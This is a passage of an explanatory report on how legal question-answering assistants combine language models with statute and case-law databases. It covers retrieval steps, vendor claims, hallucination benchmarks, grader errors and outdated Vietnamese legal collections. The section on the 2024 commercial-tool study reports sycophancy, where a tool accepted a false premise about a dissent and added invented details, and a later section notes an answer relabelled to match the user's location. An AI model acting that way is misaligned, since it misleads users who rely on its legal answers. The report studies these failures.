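# Can legal question-answering systems be trusted when their source database may be wrong or incomplete?

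## How does a legal assistant use an external database?

A legal question-answering system takes a question about the law in ordinary language and returns a written answer, usually with citations. Some of these systems serve lawyers and others serve the public. Many combine a large language model with a knowledge base. The model is a program trained on a vast body of text to write by predicting what comes next. The knowledge base is a collection of statutes, court decisions and commentary, with their dates and labels. These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique that researchers at Meta introduced in 2020. The system searches the knowledge base for texts relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes the answer from them.

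### Why developers add a database

A model used alone answers from memory, which is fixed when training ends. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, described a model's knowledge of law as strings of words memorised in its parameters, often incomplete and largely incorrect. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if a legislature amends a provision after training ends, the model still holds the old wording. A database is practical, according to Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) in *Asking For An Old Friend*, because developers can replace the statutory text when the law changes without changing the model.

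Models answer far more legal questions correctly when they can search outside sources. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 questions of United States law. An answer counted as right only if it met every point of a marking scheme written by attorneys and its citations held up. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully right with web and case-law search, and 8.7% without it. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points without search. The models without search also had only one attempt at each answer, so part of the drop may come from losing the chance to rework it. Still, the results show fairly clearly that search helps, and they suggest that the reliability of an answer then depends less on the model's memory and more on the sources.

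### One question, step by step

*LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese legal assistant of the same name from end to end. One of its examples starts with a question many workers might ask, "How much compensation can I receive if I am dismissed?"

Developers collect legal texts in a database before users ask any questions. LawCompass holds 220,000 statutory provisions from a commercial supplier and 100,000 cases from the courts' public website. The obvious risk at this stage is that some texts will be missing or arrive late. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that new legal documents, recent cases and local regulations may not enter the database promptly, and they add a live web search to narrow the gap.

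Developers then split long texts into passages, because search works better on short units. Many systems split by length, which works poorly for legal texts. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution, where one sub-item reads, in effect, "religious entities and temples of any cult". The ban on taxing them appears higher up in the article, so the sub-item on its own names some organisations but states no rule. Longer provisions can be split between passages. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) reports that 29.6% of the sections in a set of Thai statutes were too long to fit whole into a fixed-size passage, so an exception could end up in a different passage from the rule it qualifies.

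Each passage also needs labels. In LawCompass these include the title, the article number, the court, the rank of the authority and whether the provision is still valid. If someone leaves a repealed article marked as valid, every later step uses the wrong label.

Indexing makes the passages searchable. A keyword index records which words occur where. The other common method uses a separate model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A computer can then find texts of similar meaning by comparing their lists. LawCompass compares them by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures the angle between two arrows. A smaller angle is taken to mean a closer meaning. This method can fail badly on legal texts because they share so much wording. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable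 Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements and found that over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document.

The retriever, the component that selects texts from the knowledge base for a question, has to match the worker's everyday word "dismissed" to a statute about employers who unlawfully revoke or terminate a labour contract. LawCompass therefore has a language model rewrite the question in legal vocabulary, adding three to five related concepts, and then searches with both the original and the rewritten version. It searches both a keyword index and an embedding index because, as Singh and colleagues explain, keywords catch an exact section number but miss a synonym, while embeddings catch the synonym but miss the number. A system can still select the wrong text because its wording is similar. When Magesh, Surani and colleagues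 (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the commercial assistant Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source defining moral turpitude, an unrelated term.

The retriever returns far more than the model needs, so the system ranks the results and keeps a few. LawCompass puts laws of higher legal rank first. *Domain-Partitioned Hybrid RAG for Legal Reasoning* (2026), which presents an assistant for Indian law, keeps five passages by default, so an exception ranked sixth would not reach the model. Failing to find a needed text that is in the knowledge base is called a retrieval miss. If the knowledge base lacks the text, the fault is a coverage gap, which better ranking cannot fix.

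The model then receives the question and the selected passages, usually with an instruction. The Indian assistant's prompt tells the model to base its answer "strictly on the provided legal documents" and to cite them. A model can misread a passage even when it receives the right one. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Westlaw's assistant reported that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in a virtual world, but the court was describing what the defendant company had announced.

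The last step is citation. LawCompass numbers every retrieved source and instructs the model to cite only from that list, and the user can click through to the original. Its answer to the worker is that a lawfully dismissed worker is generally owed a month's wage for each year of service, and an unlawfully dismissed one twice that, under Article 87 of the Labor Contract Law. But for the cap that applies to high earners, the answer cites two web pages from outside the curated collections. The numbered links show where each text came from, but the reader still has to check whether the text supports the sentence and whether it is sound law.

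Newer assistants repeat this loop many times. In *CoCounsel Legal*, Ramanathan (2026) announced for Thomson Reuters a version of the assistant that plans its work, chooses tools, retrieves sources and changes its plan midway. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, models averaged between about 12 and 100 turns per question, and those that took more turns were not reliably more accurate. A second search can find a text that the first one missed, but it cannot correct a false text or supply one that none of the available sources contains.

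### What the vendors promised

Companies sold this design as a remedy for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements by a model, though studies and vendors define the term differently. In October 2023 LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI with "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but claimed more cautiously in the same press release that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content". Casetext, in a 2023 statement that Magesh and colleagues quote, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts", because controls required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Declining to answer when the available sources are insufficient is called abstention. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, a product director described checks that "ensure our answers are grounded in good law". Good law is a case or provision that is still valid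 authority on the point for which it is cited. By February 2024 another Thomson Reuters executive was claiming that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

These promises differ in scope. The LexisNexis promise covers only the links, and an answer can be wrong even when its links are genuine. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, by a different judge. The promises from Casetext and Thomson Reuters go further, and both rely on the quality of the collection. But in the same launch text, Thomson Reuters told users to check the sources behind every result. Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers from the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools, counting as a hallucination any answer that made a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

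### Accuracy, currency and coverage

"Reliable sources" can mean several things, and a knowledge base may have one of these qualities without the others.

Accuracy means that the stored texts match what the legislature or court issued and that their labels are correct. Scanning errors reduce accuracy, and so does poisoning, in which someone deliberately puts false text in the database so that the assistant repeats it. Currency means that amendments, repeals and new decisions enter the database soon after they happen. An exact copy of a constitution as it stood in 1999 is accurate but out of date if the constitution has since been amended. Coverage means that the database contains the texts needed to answer users' questions. A database of national statutes may be updated every night and still contain no local regulations.

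Vendors' statements tend to address one quality of a database at a time. In FastForward's *Thomson Reuters unveils AI agent for legal research*, David Wong, the company's chief product officer, says that Supreme Court decisions usually reach its research database, Westlaw, within 30 minutes. That figure doesn't cover how soon a lower court's ruling appears, or how soon older cases receive a warning label when a new decision undermines them. Coverage can also be narrow by design. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, and Magesh and colleagues blame that limited collection for its failure to give a complete answer to 62% of their queries.

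### Why a genuine legal text may be the wrong one

Tests of general-purpose RAG systems often assume that every document in the collection is true and applicable. Magesh and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in law. An authentic, accurately transcribed judgment can be the wrong authority because it comes from another jurisdiction, concerns another statute or is no longer good law.

A legal assistant first needs to find the law that was in force on the date in question. In de Martim's example, a user asks whether Brazil's constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added housing to the list of social rights in 2000. The current article includes housing but shares most of its words with earlier versions, so their embeddings lie close together and a similarity search can't reliably select the right one. A date filter addresses this by limiting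 retrieval to versions in force on the relevant date. Developers can't simply delete old versions, because a dispute about events in 1999 may still depend on the law of that year.

A legal assistant also has to recognize which opinion takes precedence. In a case about interest on clients' money held by lawyers, a larger bench of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overruled an earlier decision by a panel of the same court. Both opinions are real and cover the same facts in much the same vocabulary. Westlaw's assistant reported the panel's view as the court's holding.

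Later court decisions can change the law without changing its text. The Brazilian constitution's clause on the presumption of innocence has kept the same wording since 1988. In 1991 the courts held that it allowed imprisonment after a second-instance conviction. They reversed that position in 2009, returned to it in 2016, and reversed it again in 2019. A knowledge base containing only the clause would have accurate, current text but would not show whether such imprisonment is allowed.

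de Martim concludes that legal retrieval needs explicit records of structure, dates and official acts in place of reliance on similarity. The argument is theoretical and comes without a comparative test of systems. Some products already use part of what it asks for: LawCompass sorts by legal rank, and LexisNexis checks citations against Shepard's, a citator, which is a service that marks whether later decisions have overruled or questioned a case.

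### Correct answers and faithful answers

An answer is correct if it accurately states the law that governs the question. If the law is unsettled, a correct answer has to include that fact. An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports it, whether or not that text is right. Many computer-science papers call such an answer "grounded". Magesh and colleagues use the word more strictly, for answers that rest on valid and applicable authority. They call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply to the question. Vendors seldom specify which sense of "grounded" they mean.

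The examples below come from their study. The two that cite *Obergefell* and *Miranda* are illustrations; the other two are outputs of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. | Abortion restrictions face the "undue burden" test, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes that test as set out in *Casey*. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. |
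| **Unfaithful** | The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. | Taking back the collateral on a fraudulent loan counts as the return of part of the money, citing *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite. |

A careful reader can catch both unfaithful answers by opening the cited case, because *Miranda* has nothing to do with marriage and *Robers* contradicts the sentence that cites it. The same check does not reveal the error in the abortion answer. *Reynolds* is a real decision that no court has overturned, it describes the test, and it carried a favourable Shepard's symbol in the list of citations. To find the error, the reader has to know about, or look for, a later decision that the answer never mentions. A model that follows its sources more closely would make the same mistake more consistently, because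 the error comes from what the sources contain and how the system selected them.

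## How often are the answers wrong, and at which step?

Published error rates for legal assistants range from about 1% to more than 50%. Much of the spread comes from how researchers measure errors. Some count false claims, while others count answers that contain at least one false claim. Some check answers against the law itself, others against the retrieved passages or an expert's answer. The systems tested also span several generations of language models, and developers have since replaced most of the models behind the best-known figures.

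### The 2024 test of commercial tools

The most widely cited error rates come from Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, who tested three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and published the final version of their study in 2025. They preregistered the study, filing their questions with a public registry before running them, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

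Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, for instance because federal appeals courts disagree on the point. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise that a good answer would correct. The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 Turbo, a general model from OpenAI, without a database.

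Two competent readers can disagree about whether a case supports a sentence, so it matters how the answers were graded. One of three graders marked each answer by hand. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, marked 48 of the answers again and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for legal work, but the graders still differed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of a few points between two tools means little.

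An answer with any false or misgrounded statement counted as hallucinated. Refusals, and true answers without citations, counted as incomplete. An answer to only part of the question counted as correct if everything in it was right.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

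The figures are rounded. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 45% of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for error, and under this definition a single error is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated.

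Magesh and colleagues state that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They deliberately wrote hard questions, and only the vendors know what customers ask. They wanted to test the claim that RAG had solved hallucination, and hard questions are a fair way to do that. A firm that asks mostly routine questions might see fewer errors. But the errors were not limited to unusual points of law, since the rates for questions about a particular jurisdiction or date were only slightly higher than for general research.

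### The dispute over products and definitions

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's assistant and covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's how-to articles. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported the criticism that followed. Thomson Reuters said the product was not intended for research into primary law. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's showcase questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, and it correctly replied that she had not. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, answered that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

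The company then granted access, and the researchers added Westlaw's assistant in late May 2024. The critics were right that the first comparison was unfair, but Westlaw's assistant hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. It also answered far more questions.

LexisNexis objected to the researchers' definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the definition was broader than the company's, that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate, and that a version released in late April 2024 fixed many of the problems. These claims were hard to check because the vendors published no test results at the time. The vendors and the researchers did use the word differently, though. Mike Dahn, the Thomson Reuters executive behind the "nearly zero" claim, went on to talk about made-up case names and statutes, a much narrower meaning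 than the researchers'.

The wider definition is more useful to someone relying on the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) extends it by arguing that graders should check whether an authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. On that view, it also matters if an answer omits a controlling case. The 2024 grading largely ignored such omissions.

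### Which step failed in 2024

All three products list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare the lists with the answers and suggest causes for each hallucination. The percentages below are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. They add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
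|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the tool did not find the most relevant sources available. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, probably because it searched before identifying the issue.

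An inapplicable authority is a real legal text that does not govern the question. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by describing and citing a case about tax court deadlines.

In a reasoning error, the model has a relevant text but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The Westlaw answer about property in a virtual world is one example. In another, the tool attributed a trial court's view to the Supreme Court of Alaska, which had reversed it.

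Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user, was rare in the counted answers, and the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. Ask Practical Law AI did accept the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, and it added further false details. That answer is not in the counts because the researchers had tried the question before they registered their question set.

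Multiplying these shares by each tool's overall hallucination rate shows that poor retrieval contributed to hallucinations in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations in about 5% and 20%, respectively. Nearly all of Westlaw's extra hallucinations therefore seem to come from misreading texts it had found. These figures are rough because the Lexis+ AI column covers only about 34 answers.

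The table has no row for errors caused by a wrong or incomplete database. Magesh and colleagues believed that the Lexis and Westlaw collections held every document needed to answer the questions, so they treated a failure to find one as a retrieval error. Errors involving inapplicable authority are harder to assign to a step. An overruled case belongs in a research database, so when a tool wrongly relies on one, the case may be mislabeled, or the retriever or the model may have failed to use the label. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they could not tell which of these faults had occurred.

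A correct warning label may even make an error harder to discover. Westlaw's assistant repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the system added citations in a second pass and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. If they are right, the system dropped the citation because of the flag but kept the bad rule, so the reader lost the easiest way to discover the problem.

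### Why 1.5% of claims can spoil 20% of answers

Newer research often breaks answers into claims, the smallest statements a reader could check separately. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) does this for eight systems, which combine two retrievers with four models. The retrievers are BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which compares embeddings. The models are GPT-4, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Of the 317 questions, 149 are in English on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and 168 are in French on Luxembourg's civil code. The study reused answers from an earlier benchmark. Its newest model, GPT-5, was about a year old when the results appeared in August 2026.

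On the GDPR questions, the system that combined BM25 with GPT-5 had a claim-level hallucination rate of 1.5%, but 20.1% of its answers (30 of 149) contained at least one hallucinated claim. The answer-level rate is higher because the average answer made 17.9 claims. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, about 24% of answers would contain at least one hallucinated claim (1 − 0.985^17.9). The actual rate is a little lower because the hallucinations clustered, with half of the 30 affected answers containing more than one.

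The civil code results confirm the effect of length. The same system had a similar claim-level error rate, 1.2%, but made 7.5 claims per answer, and 8.3% of its answers were faulty. The same calculation predicts about 9%. So a vendor could report an error rate of 1.5%, counting claims, and a critic could report 20% for the same product, counting answers, and both would be accurate. The claim-level rate may be enough for someone who needs a single point from an answer, but the answer-level rate is the relevant one for someone who will act on the whole answer.

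What counts as a fault in this study is less clear. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference text contradicted it or did not support it. It is unclear which text was the reference, because Das and colleagues list expert-validated model answers among their data but discuss the results as faithfulness to the retrieved evidence. They also give a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims. If both rates used the same reference text, the strict one could never be higher, because the ordinary rate counts contradicted claims too. On the civil code, however, the strict answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5 is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate. The paper interprets the gap between the two rates, but this is not safe because they must rest on different texts or different sets of labels.

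Neither rate directly measures whether a claim correctly states the law in force. If claims are checked against the retrieved passages, a claim copied from a repealed article passes and a true claim from the model's memory fails. If they are checked against an expert's answer, a true claim that the expert left out can fail.

In the study, changing the model or the retriever made a large difference to the share of faulty answers, even when the collection stayed the same. With BM25 on the civil code, replacing Llama with GPT-5 cut the share from 45.8% to 8.3%. Replacing BM25 with E5 raised the share from 20.1% to 36.2% with GPT-5 on the GDPR, but lowered it from 45.8% to 32.1% with Llama on the civil code. A developer therefore can't assume that the better retriever for one model or body of law will be better for another.

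Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each body of law. They conclude that the main trends held, and Llama with BM25 did remain the worst. But BM25 with GPT-5, the best system on the original civil code questions, now gave faulty answers 33.8% of the time, four times its earlier rate. GPT-4 with the same retriever, which had done worse than GPT-5 on those original questions, gave faulty answers 9.9% of the time.

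Questions with a false premise were often among the hardest in the new set. One example from the original benchmark asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it has no such requirement. On the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR, between 11.5% and 53.9% of answers were faulty, depending on the system. The commercial tools of 2024 had done best on this kind of question, so systems seem to vary a great deal in their ability to correct a user.

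### The errors of automatic graders

Grading thousands of claims by hand is slow and expensive, so many researchers have another language model do it. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) checked how well that works, using 532 questions on Canadian case law. A model generated the questions from real decisions, and law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. Three models answered the questions using RAG: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that Google released in 2025, and two small open models, Qwen 3.5-9B and Gemma 4-E4B. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split each answer into claims and compared them with the documents supplied to the answering model. It marked 20% to 29% of the claims as unsupported.

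The researchers then read 25 of the rejected claims from the Gemini system and found that the grader had been too strict on 15 of them (60%). Most of these were introductory remarks or sentences that combined information from several documents. In one case, the grader rejected the claim that a significant reduction in hours counts when deciding whether someone had just cause, because the document referred to significant changes to wages. In a second sample of 25, from Gemma, about 40% of the rejections were mistaken.

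Some of the remaining faults were serious. One answer stated the opposite of a rule on solicitor-client privilege. Another presented a British Columbia decision as one from Yukon, apparently to match the user's location. Gemma treated a minority opinion in a leading case as binding law.

From these samples, Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of claims are hallucinated. The lower figure assumes that only 40% of the rejected claims were faulty. That share comes from 25 claims, so it could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. A larger problem is that the researchers reread only claims the grader had rejected, so the samples can't be used to estimate how many faulty claims it accepted. The 8% figure corrects for the grader's harshness, and the true rate could be lower or higher.

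Using a different grader would also change individual verdicts. The team repeated the grading with two other models, whose verdicts correlated with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro at only 0.68 and 0.73. The same caution applies to the claim-level results of Das and colleagues, who leave expert review of the hallucination labels to future work.

### Tests of newer products

Independent tests of current products are still scarce. *VLAIR* (2025), by the evaluation company Vals AI, compared three specialist research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who did not use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions on US law, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, the month before OpenAI released GPT-5.

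The four AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer with the right conclusion and a minor error got two, so a score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. The overall score also covered the quality of the citations and the presentation. The products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers may have scored lower partly because their shorter answers left out points that the marking scheme required.

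Access to a specialist database made a modest difference. The legal tools scored on average six points higher than ChatGPT for citations, but about the same for accuracy. ChatGPT had better citations only on questions that needed the most recent information. It searched the open web by default, whereas legal products often search only their own collections. On one such question, about state rules for hospital aid applications, none of the legal tools found the Colorado law, so none could report that the state had recently repealed it.

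The test was probably easier than real research in one way, because each question specified where to look, for example in California primary law, so the product didn't have to work out the jurisdiction. Even so, scores for the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction were 14 points lower on average.

The choice of participants also limits the result. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for the legal research part of an earlier study opted out when it became a separate report. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

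In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the two market leaders on a narrower task. Westlaw and Lexis+ AI both sell tools that survey the law of all fifty states. The researchers asked these tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state may deduct overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile every year. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI's got 64%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

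Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the key but also reported 596 that were not in it. For Alaska, it cited unrelated sections as authority for the food-benefit deduction. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false reports, 97, but found only 29% of the laws. It left Alabama off its list, although an Alabama statute authorises the deduction. Omissions are harder for a lawyer to catch because, unlike false reports, they come with no citation to check.

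A research tool called STARA scored 83% on the same questions. It adds definitions and cross-references to each provision and then has a language model judge the provisions one by one. Some of the researchers had helped build it, so this was not an independent test of STARA. They found that many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. For example, the government lawyers had missed self-employment assistance programmes or laws in five states. After corrections, STARA's score rose to 92%.

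Afane and colleagues made these corrections only for STARA, so some of the 596 false alarms from Westlaw may also have been real laws. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, against 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. Customers face the same limit, but it makes the 58% a poor measure of the quality of Westlaw's database.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

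| Test | Systems and their generation | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Three commercial tools, spring 2024; Westlaw's apparently built on GPT-4 | Answers with a false or misgrounded statement | 17% to 33% |
| Vals AI | Three legal tools and ChatGPT, July 2025 | Accuracy points lost | 19% to 22% |
| Afane and colleagues | Westlaw and Lexis+ AI survey tools, as tested for a March 2026 paper; underlying models not given | Wrong yes-or-no answers | 42% and 36% |
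| Das and colleagues | BM25 with GPT-5, a 2025 model | Answers with at least one unsupported claim, original questions | 8% and 20% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 3.5-9B, Gemma 4-E4B | Claims that the grader found unsupported | 20% to 29% |

The rows of the table measure different things, so they don't show whether systems have improved. Stricter marking alone can change the scores. In the 2026 test by Drozdov and colleagues, the best model was newer than any that Vals AI tested, yet it got fewer than half of the questions fully right, because an answer failed if it had one missing point or bad citation. The same answers would have scored higher with partial credit.

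Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that existing studies measure only how often particular tools fail at one moment. To decide how far to rely on a tool, lawyers also need to know how serious its failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. The 2024 study counted misnaming the judge who wrote an opinion the same as giving a wrong filing deadline. Williams adds that the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available, even though lawyers are expected under court rules and ethics guidance to understand the limits of their tools.

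### Database errors and model errors

Zhao and colleagues come closest to separating the steps. They ran each model twice. In one run, the model worked from whatever the retriever found. In the other, the retriever could search only the decisions the human experts had used, so the model always worked from relevant cases.

Giving the models better documents reduced the rate of unsupported claims by only two to five percentage points, but it raised the share of claims that matched the expert's answer by 14 to 16 points, for instance from 43% to 58% for Gemini. This suggests that unsupported claims come mainly from the model, while poor retrieval tends to produce answers that accurately reflect the wrong cases. Checking only whether the retrieved documents support an answer would miss most of these retrieval errors.

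The size of the second effect is uncertain. Several lines of cases can support a sound answer, but the grading penalised a system for relying on good cases the expert had not used. When experts reviewed the retrieved documents for 30 questions, they found that a fair number of the supposedly irrelevant ones were relevant.

This experiment separates the retriever's errors from the model's, but it can't show what happens when the database is wrong or incomplete. The researchers generated every question from a decision in the collection, so the collection always contained a relevant decision. They also largely ignored whether a decision was still current and how much authority its court had. Das and colleagues likewise used fixed collections and compared only retrievers and models.

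The products in the Vals AI test reported that they could not find the right documents in 18 of roughly 800 answers, eight each from Midpage and ChatGPT and two from Alexi. The report does not establish whether the text was missing from the collection or the search failed to find it. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to remove or falsify the governing text while keeping the questions, the retriever and the model the same, and none of these five tests did that.

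## What errors and gaps do legal databases contain?

Researchers examining legal collections have found outdated texts, wrong labels and large gaps. These faults arise before any model processes the texts, and many caused problems for lawyers long before AI assistants existed.

### Old law in a Vietnamese collection

*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (Bui and Tran Minh, 2026) studies the largest open collection of Vietnamese law, taken from the country's largest legal website. The collection holds 573,851 documents and 109,543 questions with published answers. Such answers are attractive material for a question-answering system because they address everyday problems and cite their sources.

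The citations are hard for a computer to follow. One answer refers to "Clause 3, Article 101 of this Code" without naming the code or its version. Bui and Tran Minh wrote software that works out the law from the surrounding text and chooses a version. If the answer gives the law's number or year, the software uses that to choose. Otherwise, it usually picks the version in force on the day the answer appeared. If the answer's wording fits another version much better, the software switches to that one. It matched 91% of 67,868 cited provisions to a dated version of a law.

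The software could identify cited law in 78,361 answers. Of these, 28,540 (36%) cite at least one law that is no longer in force. Most of them (23,803) cite a law that was in force when the answer appeared but has since been replaced. On 1 January 2025, for example, the site explained how much leave a husband gets after his wife's caesarean, quoting the 2014 Law on Social Insurance word for word. A new law replaced that law six months later.

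The remaining errors are harder to excuse because they were present at publication. The site published 8,116 answers citing a law that was no longer in force on the day of publication. One answer from April 2026 quotes the 2012 Labor Code, whose successor took effect in January 2021. The site also published 4,817 answers citing a law that had not yet come into force. These groups overlap because one answer can cite several laws. At least 3,379 answers cite both a law that lapsed after publication and one that lapsed before it.

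Of the answers published in 2016, 59% cite old law, as do 57% of those from 2023. Even among answers from 2026, 16% do, so an occasional clean-up would not keep the collection current.

All these counts depend on the website's labels for whether a law is in force, and on repeal clauses the software extracted from the texts. Bui and Tran Minh did not check them against the official gazette, and they describe the dates recorded for the Criminal Code as unreliable.

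### Why a replaced law does not make an answer wrong

A new law often keeps much of the law it replaces. Of the 186 articles of the 2012 Labor Code that the software could read, 113 resemble an article in the 2019 code at least loosely in wording. An answer that cites the old article may therefore still state the rule correctly. The old law may also be the one that applies if the question concerns past events.

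A database that holds only the current version of a legal text can still support a correct answer about an earlier year if that version includes past rules. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) gives an example from German rules on the minimum number of certain operations a hospital must perform. The current version states that the minimum for complex pancreatic surgery was 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024. Consolidated Korean texts similarly keep the supplementary provisions of earlier amendments.

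The 36% that Bui and Tran Minh report is the share of answers that someone should check again, and their software lists all 28,540 of them. It is not an error rate, because they did not grade the answers for correctness. An answer that cites current law can still be wrong. The software confirms that an answer quotes a provision, but it would pass a quotation taken out of context.

### Misleading numbers and labels

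When a new law replaces an old one, it often uses the same article numbers for different rules. For example, Article 111 of Vietnam's 2012 Labor Code dealt with annual leave, but Article 111 of the 2019 code deals with weekly breaks, and annual leave is now in Article 113. The software found 178 article numbers in both codes. For 155 of them (87%), the two articles share less than a quarter of their three-word sequences.

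In June 2024 the website answered a question about teachers' summer holidays by citing "Art. 111, Labor Code" and quoting the annual leave rule from the 2012 code. A reader who looks up Article 111 in the current code will find the rule on weekly breaks. An assistant that stores old answers with current statutes and links them by article number could match an answer to the wrong rule in the same way.

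The problem extends well beyond the Labor Code. Bui and Tran Minh used the wording of the answers to confirm that 4,357 citations refer to older versions of laws. For 2,525 of these (58%), the latest version of the law either has no article with the cited number or has one that differs from what the answer quotes.

Document numbers can be just as misleading. Each local authority in Vietnam numbers its own decisions, so two provinces can issue decisions with the same number. Local authorities used 11,690 full numbers, and more than one authority used 5,575 (48%) of them. The most common, 01/2024/QĐ-UBND, appears on 72 decisions, each from a different province, city or district, on subjects from public finance to education. A developer who identifies decisions by number alone could overwrite one province's rules with another's. Of the collection's 550,654 distinct laws, 231,510 (42%) are local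 documents that need the issuer's name to identify them.

Some labels give the wrong number of articles. The website lists the 2019 Labor Code as having 34 articles, but the text has 220. The listed count is too low for 31% of the 319,024 documents whose articles the software could read. Someone reading the code wouldn't notice the error, because the text includes all 220 articles. But a developer who used the label to check for missing text would accept a copy that lacked 186 articles.

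Preparing the texts for search can create new gaps. The software that Bui and Tran Minh used recovered only 186 of the 242 articles in the 2012 code, missing two long runs of consecutive articles. They did not count citations to missing articles as errors because most of those articles were probably lost in processing.

### How a consolidated statute is made

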